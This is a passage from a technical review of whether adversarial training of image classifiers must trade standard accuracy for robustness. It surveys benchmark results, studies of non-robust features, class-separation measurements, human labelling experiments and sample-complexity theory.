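| 8/255 | 92.20% / 0.00% | 79.57% / 41.93% | 84.72% / 37.56% |

Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 2.6, 5.7 and 12.6 points, so each doubling of the limit slightly more than doubled the loss. The robust accuracies are not directly comparable across rows, because the adversary gets stronger with each row. The loss also depends on the network, since the network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points at 8/255.

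At 8/255, the half-and-half batches restored 5.2 points of standard accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Standard accuracy was still 7.5 points below the ordinary network's. Tsipras and colleagues describe the gain and the loss as roughly proportional in most cases.

When the perturbation limit is small enough, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy very little. With an ℓ2 limit of 20/255, or about 0.08, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.60% to 84.70% and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.43 points. On MNIST, standard accuracy rose slightly, from 99.31% to 99.36% with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 and to 99.41% with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so these gains amount to five and ten images, which could easily be chance. The gain in robust accuracy with the ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, from 29.45% to 95.05%, was far too large to be chance. With an ℓ∞ limit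 of 0.3, standard accuracy fell to 97.37%.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* gives similar results for larger photographs. The table shows the standard accuracy of four architectures on ImageNet100 as the training limit rises. The limits are evidently ℓ2 lengths, since a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1 could not change by 3.

| Architecture | Ordinary | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
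|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.00% | 79.28% | 77.16% | 74.30% | 69.88% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.50% | 80.22% | 79.92% | 75.64% | 69.22% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | 83.24% | 82.16% | 81.20% | 76.26% |
| VGG-16 | 82.52% | 80.02% | 78.62% | 73.86% | 66.46% |

At the smallest limit, ResNet-50 gained 0.28 points, again too little to rule out chance, while its accuracy under attack rose from 45.92% to 73.60%. At the largest limit, every network lost accuracy, but VGG-16 lost 16 points and DenseNet-161 only 7. Despite its smaller loss, DenseNet-161 was the most robust of the four at that limit, with 54.24% accuracy under attack.

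A small loss of standard accuracy sometimes means that training produced no robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studied fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a single attack step. A CIFAR-10 network trained on plain FGSM examples at 8/255 kept 84.89% standard accuracy, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. A modified single-step method avoided this failure and gave 79.81% standard and 42.43% robust accuracy. At 2/255 and 4/255, its standard accuracies were 89.02% and 85.71%. The modified method's three standard accuracies are within a point of those Tsipras and colleagues obtained in 2018 with a different network.

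### Matched networks on ImageNet

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of several architectures on the full ImageNet task, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 75.9% to 66.1% for ResNet-50, from 77.3% to 70.4% for ResNet-101, and from 78.2% to 72.4% for ResNet-152. The loss shrank with depth, from 9.8 points to 5.8.

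The study also tested the networks on images from other sources, without any adversary. On new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 scored 53.0% against the ordinary network's 63.3%, about the same loss as before. On ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, it scored 9.1% against 17.9%. But the robust network did better on drawings, cartoons and other renditions (40.3% against 35.4%) and on photographs that a computer had redrawn in different artistic styles (13.2% against 7.4%). The robust versions of the two deeper ResNets also did better on both.

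Adversarial training thus does not make a network worse on every kind of image. Changing a photograph's style removes much of its texture but keeps the outlines of objects, so the gains on restyled photographs fit the idea that robust networks rely less on fine detail. That detail helps on ordinary photographs, which are usually used to measure standard accuracy.

### Why the choice of baseline changes the answer

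VanillaBench, which Bunzel released in July 2026, covers many more networks. It takes 186 robust models from four RobustBench tracks and subtracts an ordinary model's standard accuracy from that of each robust one. Bunzel used several kinds of ordinary baseline:

- the best, the median, and the median of the ten best models on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, with and without models that used extra training data
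- the best model published by the end of the robust model's own year
- a model with the same architecture, or a similar one if nobody had published a figure for the exact design

The table gives the average loss in percentage points. The last column compares only the ten most robust models in each track with the best ordinary model.

| Track and number of models | Against best | Against median | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only | Ten most robust, against best |
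|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 (98) | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 (20) | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 (38) | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 (30) | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes instead of ten. Robust networks lose much more accuracy on it under the same ℓ∞ limit.

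The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's catalogue, a version of the Swin-L network, has 78.80% standard and 62.12% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary model, which reaches 91.0%, but only 3.8 points below that of the median ordinary model. The 12.2-point gap is useful to someone who could deploy any available classifier and wants to know how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a robust one. It is a weaker measure of the effect of adversarial training itself, because the 91% model also differs in training data and architecture. Using the year-matched baseline instead of the best ordinary model gives almost the same gap, because ordinary models had already reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10 by 2019 and improved very little afterwards.

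Even the same-architecture figures are uncertain, because about half of the matches use a similar architecture as a proxy, and one of the CIFAR-100 proxies appears to be wrong. Bunzel puts the top CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% standard accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly the figure used for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, a widely used smaller network of the same family, has a CIFAR-100 baseline of only 80.75%, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The 14.0-point average for exact matches is therefore more reliable than the 17.5-point average for all matches, although it comes from only ten models.

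Two other choices probably make the accuracy loss between matched models look too small. For common ImageNet architectures, Bunzel took the baseline accuracy from the original training recipe, although later recipes improve it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many robust models trained on millions of synthetic images that the ordinary models with the same architecture did not have. A few robust models are even more accurate than their baselines, by at most 0.4 points, and either choice could explain such small margins.

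The averages also include models that few people would now choose. One CIFAR-10 entry is a five-layer network whose designers wanted a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Its standard accuracy is 44.73%, almost 55 points below the best ordinary model. Four of the 98 "robust" models have standard accuracies between 89% and 94%, but their robust accuracy on RobustBench is 1.35% or less. They reduce the average accuracy loss even though they provide almost no robustness.

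Some figure captions in VanillaBench contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ track exceeds 64% standard accuracy, but the average in the table is 87.49%. The individual entries on RobustBench are consistent with the table.

### The leaderboards in 2026

April 2026 copies of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards list no model from 2025 or 2026, and Bunzel's catalogue also ends in 2024. Researchers still use these older models. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026, tested 17 ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench alongside the four it used to generate its images.

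The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255. It is a very large network, WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.14% standard accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. Both kinds of accuracy have risen since 2018, so better methods can improve both. There is still a trade-off in practice if an ordinary network with the same resources would have higher standard accuracy.

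Bunzel considers a different CIFAR-10 model the most robust because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%. RobustBench ranks that model second because an attack adapted to its design lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

The leaderboard allows a closer comparison for one architecture, WideResNet-28-10. A robust version trained with 20 million synthetic images has 92.44% standard accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. The ordinary version has 94.78% standard accuracy, so the robust version loses 2.3 points. Bunzel uses a different published result for the ordinary version, 96.0%, which would make the loss 3.6 points, or about 50% larger.

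The losses are larger on CIFAR-100. The top entry on RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 75.22% standard accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. The best robust WideResNet-28-10 has 73.85% standard accuracy and 39.18% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is 6.9 points below the 80.75% baseline for that architecture.

Some entries combine a robust network with an ordinary one and lose much less standard accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one such combination has 83.08% standard and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is nearly eight points higher than the top entry's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. Another has 85.21% standard and 38.72% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a combination has 95.23% standard and 68.06% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is slightly higher than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10's, but the comparison is not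 fair because the combination contains several larger networks. Comparing each combination with its own ordinary component would be fairer.

### Robust vision-language encoders

Many newer vision systems do not learn a fixed set of classes. CLIP, a widely used example, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Training makes the list for a picture similar to the list for its caption. To classify a new picture, the system compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no training examples labelled with the classes in the test.

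The usual way to make CLIP robust is to continue its training briefly on adversarial images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) did this with captioned pictures from the web, the kind of data CLIP originally learned from. The resulting model, which uses a fairly small image encoder called ViT-B/32, averaged 55.84% standard accuracy across the test datasets and 38.39% robust accuracy over three attacks, including AutoAttack. These averages do not show how much accuracy the model lost through robust training, since that depends on the original CLIP model's accuracy on the same datasets. The ℓ∞ limit was only 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, so the robust accuracy is not comparable with the 62.12% of the best ImageNet model in Bunzel's catalogue. FARE, which continues training without labels, kept more standard accuracy.

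Other work with direct comparisons does report a loss. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested robust versions of CLIP on 13 image datasets and found that they performed much better under attack but lost some standard accuracy. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that earlier methods, which continued CLIP's training on adversarial ImageNet images, greatly reduced its accuracy on unaltered images. Its own model, ΔCLIP, used adversarial images from the start of training and largely kept CLIP's ability to classify images without task-specific training examples. This suggests that part of the earlier models' loss came from brief training on a narrower set of images rather than from robustness itself.

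Robustness to small perturbations does not carry over reliably to natural changes in images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary and robust CLIP models on images with difficult natural variation, testing classification, segmentation (labelling each pixel with the object it belongs to) and answering questions about pictures. The robust models did worse in most cases.

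## Do real images force a choice between accuracy and robustness?

Nobody has shown that real images force a choice between accuracy and robustness at the usual perturbation limits. Real images do contain non-robust features, like the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. Ordinary networks use those features, but an accurate classifier might not need them if other patterns identify the object equally well. Images of different classes lie far apart compared with ε, and people recognise objects despite the perturbations. Both observations suggest that accurate classifiers might not need non-robust features, but neither is conclusive. The answer also depends on the perturbation limit, because a large enough change alters what an image shows.

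### Learning from non-robust features alone

To find out whether photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built a training set in which no other features should help. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, a feature is

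useful if E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful if E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0, where the minimum runs over every permitted δ

A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Ilyas and colleagues could not list such features in a photograph, so they used a trained network to find them:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
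3. Run PGD to find a perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, that makes the network answer "cat".
4. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat".

To a person, every picture in the resulting set seems to have the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. The network was right 63.3% of the time when the new classes had been chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images.

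In a reply to this experiment, Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations also add faint robust features of the new class, which can give a network a small amount of test accuracy. A second version of the dataset largely avoids this problem by giving all images of one class the same wrong label. If every dog is labeled a cat, a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will call real dogs cats and lose test accuracy. The network trained on this version still reached 43.7% test accuracy.

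These scores come from new images, so accidental correlations in the training set cannot explain them. The experiment with fives and sevens was weaker in this respect, because some of the faint patterns might have been chance. On an ImageNet subset with nine groups of animals, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule. These results are harder to interpret than those on CIFAR-10 because dogs make up 118 of the subset's 203 ImageNet classes, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test images have the same proportions.

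### Removing the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a training set that keeps only robust features. They started with an adversarially trained network, whose second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers that the last layer uses to classify it. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network produced nearly the same list for both. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The features that the robust network uses should then match the label, while anything left over from the unrelated image should be useless for predicting it.

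The table compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on datasets made from it. The control dataset was made the same way, but with an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
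| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a moderately robust network when only the images were changed, so fragility depends partly on the data. But this network had lower standard accuracy than the adversarially trained network, and less than a third of its robust accuracy at the larger perturbation limit.

Later tests with AutoAttack were even less encouraging. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, measured 18.93% robust accuracy for a network trained on a robust set, again with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, they measured 12.37% in one test and 3.52% in another. They conclude that fragility does not come from the data alone.

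### What kind of patterns are these?

Preetum Nakkiran replied to Ilyas and colleagues by constructing adversarial examples that do not rely on non-robust features. These examples did not fool other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have several causes. Their explanation best fits the examples that fool many networks. When they trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

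Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, asked whether non-robust features are separate from the patterns people see. A non-robust feature might respond to a dataset artefact unrelated to the object, or to a small part of a recognisable pattern, such as the whiskers in a cat's face. They trained a network on mislabelled images, so that it should learn only non-robust features, and then tested it on images built to contain only robust ones.

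If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network would do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it scored 21% to 23% on test sets built from networks with several levels of robustness. With the fixed-rule labels, which guard against leakage, it scored 11% to 14%. The margin over guessing was wider on small versions of the nine animal groups, where a network trained with fixed-rule labels scored 22% to 24% and guessing would give about 11%.

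These results suggest that some non-robust features are parts of robust patterns. In the artificial task, the weak features are independent of the strong one once the label is known, so they always add information. But a classifier that already recognises a cat's whole face gains less from detecting its whiskers. The more the features overlap, the less accuracy a robust classifier has to give up.

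Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features are useful at all outside ordinary supervised training, where the network learns from labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and used them for three kinds of training without labels:

- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise two altered copies of the same picture
- masked-image modelling, in which it fills in missing parts
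- diffusion, in which it removes noise from pictures

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's learned features and divided its accuracy by that of the same method on the original images. The lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratio for the non-robust set was 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with diffusion.

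Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one kind of learning. This is evidence about what the features are, but they are still useful for standard accuracy because they help a classifier predict the labels of new images. Training without labels also does little to make a network learn faint patterns that are mainly useful for predicting labels.

### Gradients that people can interpret

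If adversarial training removes non-robust features, the remaining features should look more meaningful to people. Tsipras and colleagues checked this by plotting the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping.

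Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with much larger limits than in training. On CIFAR-10, they attacked networks trained at 4/255 with ℓ∞ changes to the images of up to 0.125, or about 32/255. Attacking an ordinary network produced noisy versions of the original images, while attacking a robust one often produced images that looked like an object of another class. Blending such an image with the original gave a smooth transition between the two. They judged these images by eye and describe the gradient experiments as exploratory.

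Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result. When the features of two classes follow normal distributions, adversarial training can turn the gradient towards the line that joins the class averages. In the two-feature task that illustrated Kumano's formulas, the gradient of the most accurate rule is about 67° away from that line, while the gradient of the most robust rule is only about 10° away. Following the robust rule's gradient therefore changes an example into something close to a typical member of the other class.

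Robust networks can have interpretable gradients and still categorize images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between two categories for these pictures. The four classifiers in the main comparison predicted their choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores were near 50% partly because each picture was designed to make two networks disagree. A more telling comparison used pictures designed to divide other networks, on which the classifiers did better than chance but still clearly worse than people. Another 17 robust models showed the same pattern.

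### How far apart are images of different classes?

Real images contain non-robust features and ordinary networks use them, but this does not show that an accurate classifier has to use them. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in some tasks ordinary training learns a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. A classifier with both properties would have to give each image's correct label at every point within ε of it. This is impossible only if the regions around images of different classes overlap, or if some images have no definite label.

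Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, therefore measured the distances between classes in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographed digits from house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a version of the animal subset described above. They used the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They call data r-separated if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart.

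| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Perturbation limit ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than 2ε, so the regions around these images do not overlap. Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicates, because SVHN contains one picture twice with different labels and Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs. No classifier can label both copies correctly, with or without an adversary.

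They then proved that r-separated data always allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate and stays correct under any perturbation of size up to r. The proof constructs one. For a picture x, let dist(x, i) be its distance to the nearest possible picture of class i, and define a score for each class:

fᵢ(x) = dist(x, i) / r

The classifier chooses the class with the lowest score. It is robust for the following reasons:

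1. Moving a picture by a distance s changes its distance to any class by at most s, so each score changes by at most s/r. A function whose rate of change has such a limit near the data is called locally Lipschitz, here with constant 1/r.
2. An unaltered picture has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class.
3. A perturbation of size r can raise the correct class's score to 1 at most and can lower the others only to 1. A smaller perturbation leaves the correct class strictly ahead.

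If the CIFAR-10 distances held for all pictures of those classes, r would be 0.106. An adversary with ε = 0.031 could move a picture of a deer at most 0.031 from the set of all deer pictures. The altered picture would still be at least 0.181 from every picture of another class, and the classifier would label it "deer".

Yang and colleagues also built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

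### What the distances leave open

The classifier in the proof requires every possible picture of each class. With only a training set, the natural substitute is to give a new picture the label of the closest training image. The measured distances do not guarantee that this works. A test picture of a deer is at least 0.220 from every training image of another class, but it could be even further from every training deer. There may therefore be a robust and accurate classifier but no practical way to learn it from the available images.

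The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, so such a classifier might not exist for new photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, and that high accuracy and robustness should therefore be possible on those sets.

A sample can have well-separated classes even when the trade-off is unavoidable, as the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues shows. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, no classifier can achieve both the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy at ε = 0.06. Yet in a sample of 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the two closest examples of opposite classes would typically differ by about 4.4 in some feature. That is more than 70 times ε, whereas the smallest distance between classes in CIFAR-10 is about seven times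 the ε used for that dataset. The sample would easily pass the separation test, and a classifier that had memorised it could be perfectly accurate and robust on those 50,000 examples, but the trade-off would remain on new ones.

The distances are so large because examples with thousands of noisy features nearly always differ widely in at least one feature, even within a class. Similarly, two CIFAR-10 images lie within 0.212 of each other only if none of their 3,072 values differs by more than 54 of the 255 steps. Two pictures of different scenes will rarely be that similar, even if they show the same kind of object.

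Yang and colleagues object that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires a perturbation limit of at least 2η, while usual limits are much smaller than the distance between classes. But 2η is the difference between the class averages of a single weak feature, which is 0.06 in this example. It should not be compared with the distance between individual examples, which is at least 4.4 in a typical sample. A comparison with photographs would require knowing how much the averages of their non-robust features differ between classes, which cannot be worked out from distances between pairs of images.

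The separation measurements rule out one explanation for why adversarial training fails on these datasets at the usual limits, namely that it requires two different labels for the same point. They do not establish whether the robust content of a photograph is enough to determine its label. The most direct way to find out is to ask people.

### When a permitted change alters the true label

The definition of robust accuracy assumes that no permitted perturbation changes what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this assumption can fail. They study the opposite of the usual adversarial error: a perturbation changes the true label, but the network is too robust to change its answer.

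Every image has a smallest perturbation that turns it into a picture of an object from another class. If the perturbation limit ε is smaller than this, robustness within the limit does not harm accuracy, though larger changes that don't alter the true class may still fool the network. If ε is larger, a network that gives the same answer for every permitted perturbation must be wrong about some of the resulting images.

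A better measure of distance could avoid the dilemma if it always placed pictures of the same object closer together than pictures of different objects. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify perfectly by looking for the nearest labelled example. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms lack this property. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a change of ℓ2 length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

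To test real networks, Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that turn one handwritten digit into another. For each of 100 MNIST test images, a program rotated and shifted training images of other digits to find the closest match, then moved the test image towards that match within the limit on the size of the change. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

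| ℓ∞ limit | Automatic changes that altered the label | Manual changes that altered the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Robust networks often missed these changes. On the successful automatic changes at 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, and one of the robust designs agreed 8% of the time. At 0.3, the ordinary network agreed 33% of the time and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did, although these figures come from only about 20 images. Networks trained with limits below 0.1 were also worse than the ordinary network at detecting the larger changes.

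One defence was proven to give at least 87% of MNIST test images their correct test label under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4, but it still often disagreed with people about the changed images. On the 100 automatic changes, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 manual changes, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change has made that label wrong.

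Yang and colleagues measured distances that point to the same problem. The two closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, so with ε = 0.4, some image lies within 0.4 of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. At their limit of 0.1, no such overlap occurs among the images they measured.

Excessive robustness need not reduce standard accuracy on a narrow test set. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, so the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, even after a change of 0.4. A network can rely on this number and still do well on MNIST, even though it does not define an 8. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by also rotating and shifting the digits during training, but networks trained at large perturbation limits still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

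For colour photographs, it is less certain how large a change must be to alter the label. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments where changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and where a change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another class in that dataset. Both changes are well above the usual limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

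### Attacked images that people cannot label

Some CIFAR-10 images change their apparent label even at a perturbation size of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 test images that their best network, which tops the RobustBench list, misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked images and then the originals, rating their confidence as high or low each time. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

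An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, or about 7% of the full test set of 10,000. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, often because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

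Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so most of its errors are still errors by human standards. Some of those images may have been hard to recognise even before the attack, since CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and people made mistakes on the originals too.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal test in which a lecture audience saw two CIFAR-100 images that an attack had changed by no more than 8/255. Choosing from a short list of classes, most people labeled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, as the attack intended. The test used only two images and restricted the possible answers, so it cannot show how often such small changes alter what people see.

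Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that attacks during adversarial training also create invalid images. The network then learns to call a picture a horse when it looks like a deer, which could lower its accuracy on real deer. Any accuracy lost this way results from letting the attack change some images too much, and a limit suited to each image would avoid it.

### Human vision as an existence proof

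People are the usual example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust. If they can recognise objects without being misled by small perturbations, photographs must contain enough robust information, and some network should be able to use it. Zimmerli and colleagues covered images from ten ImageNet classes with geometric patterns of increasing difficulty. Six people labelled more than 93% correctly at every level, while most of the networks tested did much worse. However, the patterns were plainly visible and were not designed to fool people.

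Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use non-robust features that people ignore. Human vision would then be an example of the trade-off instead of a counterexample. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, the best current networks may depend on non-robust features and lose accuracy when training removes them.

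The results of Bartoldson and colleagues allow a rough check on CIFAR-10. On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, 25% lower than their score on the originals. Even if they made no mistakes on the other 7,371 images, their standard accuracy would be about 96% or 97%. The best ordinary networks reach 99.4%, so the reply of Tsipras and colleagues holds for this benchmark, at least for these three people.

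Under the same assumption, people would label 90.46% of the attacked images correctly. This figure is best treated as an upper bound on human robust accuracy, because the attacks targeted a network. A fair test would search for the perturbations that most mislead a particular person, but nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain to guide that search.

Other experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues review suggest the true figure is lower. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) fooled people with adversarial images made using ordinary networks, but only when viewing time was short. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) used small ℓ2 perturbations to change what people saw in ImageNet photographs, and attacks on robust networks produced more effective images than attacks on ordinary ones. Extra viewing time may not help in some of these cases. Guo and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in the primate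 visual system are also susceptible to adversarial perturbations.

People nevertheless seem to recognise objects differently from current robust networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample this set for cats, they started from random noise and changed it until the network gave "cat" a probability of at least 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions. Real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure.

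A set of images that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost any image, which would explain why a small change is enough to make a network label a dog "cat". Across 18 networks, those whose class sets had fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy. But even the most robust networks accepted a far larger range of images than people would, and only samples from their lowest-dimensional classes began to resemble the right object. The accuracy these networks lose is therefore a poor guide to how much a more human-like classifier would lose.

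On CIFAR-10, the estimates of human standard and robust accuracy are higher than the best robust network's scores of 93.68% and 73.71%. The estimates suggest that networks could improve a good deal on both measures, although the estimate of human robust accuracy may be too high. They do not show that a classifier could keep the 99.4% standard accuracy of the best ordinary networks and be as robust as people. The last two or three points of standard accuracy may depend on features that people do not use, and it is not known whether those features are non-robust.

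## Why can training lose accuracy when an accurate, robust classifier exists?

Adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, because training has to find that classifier from a limited number of examples. Of the explanations that don't require a trade-off in principle, limited data has the best support, while the evidence that current networks are too small is weaker. The training objective can also contribute, since adversarial training with few examples and certain kinds of attack lowers even robust accuracy.

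### Robust accuracy takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a two-class task in which one training example is enough for high standard accuracy but not for robustness. Each of the d features is normally distributed with the same variance and with mean yθᵢ, where y is the label and θᵢ is unknown. The natural learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

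Suppose there are 10,000 features with means of +1 or −1 and a noise standard deviation of 5. The weights learned from one training example are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out across the features, so the classifier labels more than 99.9% of new examples correctly. The noise also makes the weights larger, so small changes to the features can change the classifier's output more. If an ℓ∞ adversary can change each feature by up to ε = 0.25, accuracy falls to just under 50%. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights, and accuracy then exceeds 99.9% both with and without the attack.

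Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning in this task takes between ε²√d / log d and ε²√d examples, up to constant factors. With ε fixed, robust learning with a hundred times as many features takes roughly ten times as many examples, while one example is still enough for standard accuracy. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm because, after a few examples, the learner's best estimate of each θᵢ is still smaller than ε. The adversary can therefore subtract the whole estimate from a new example, which leaves the learner with no information about the example's class.

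Tsipras and colleagues point out that this task has no trade-off when data are unlimited. The theorem also concerns only robust accuracy, so it does not by itself explain why standard accuracy falls.

Image experiments show a similar gap. One of Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified almost all its training images under attack, but only 47% of test images under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

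The amount of extra data needed depends on the distribution. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is again enough for robustness. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The extra examples don't need labels. For the task with normal features, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice.

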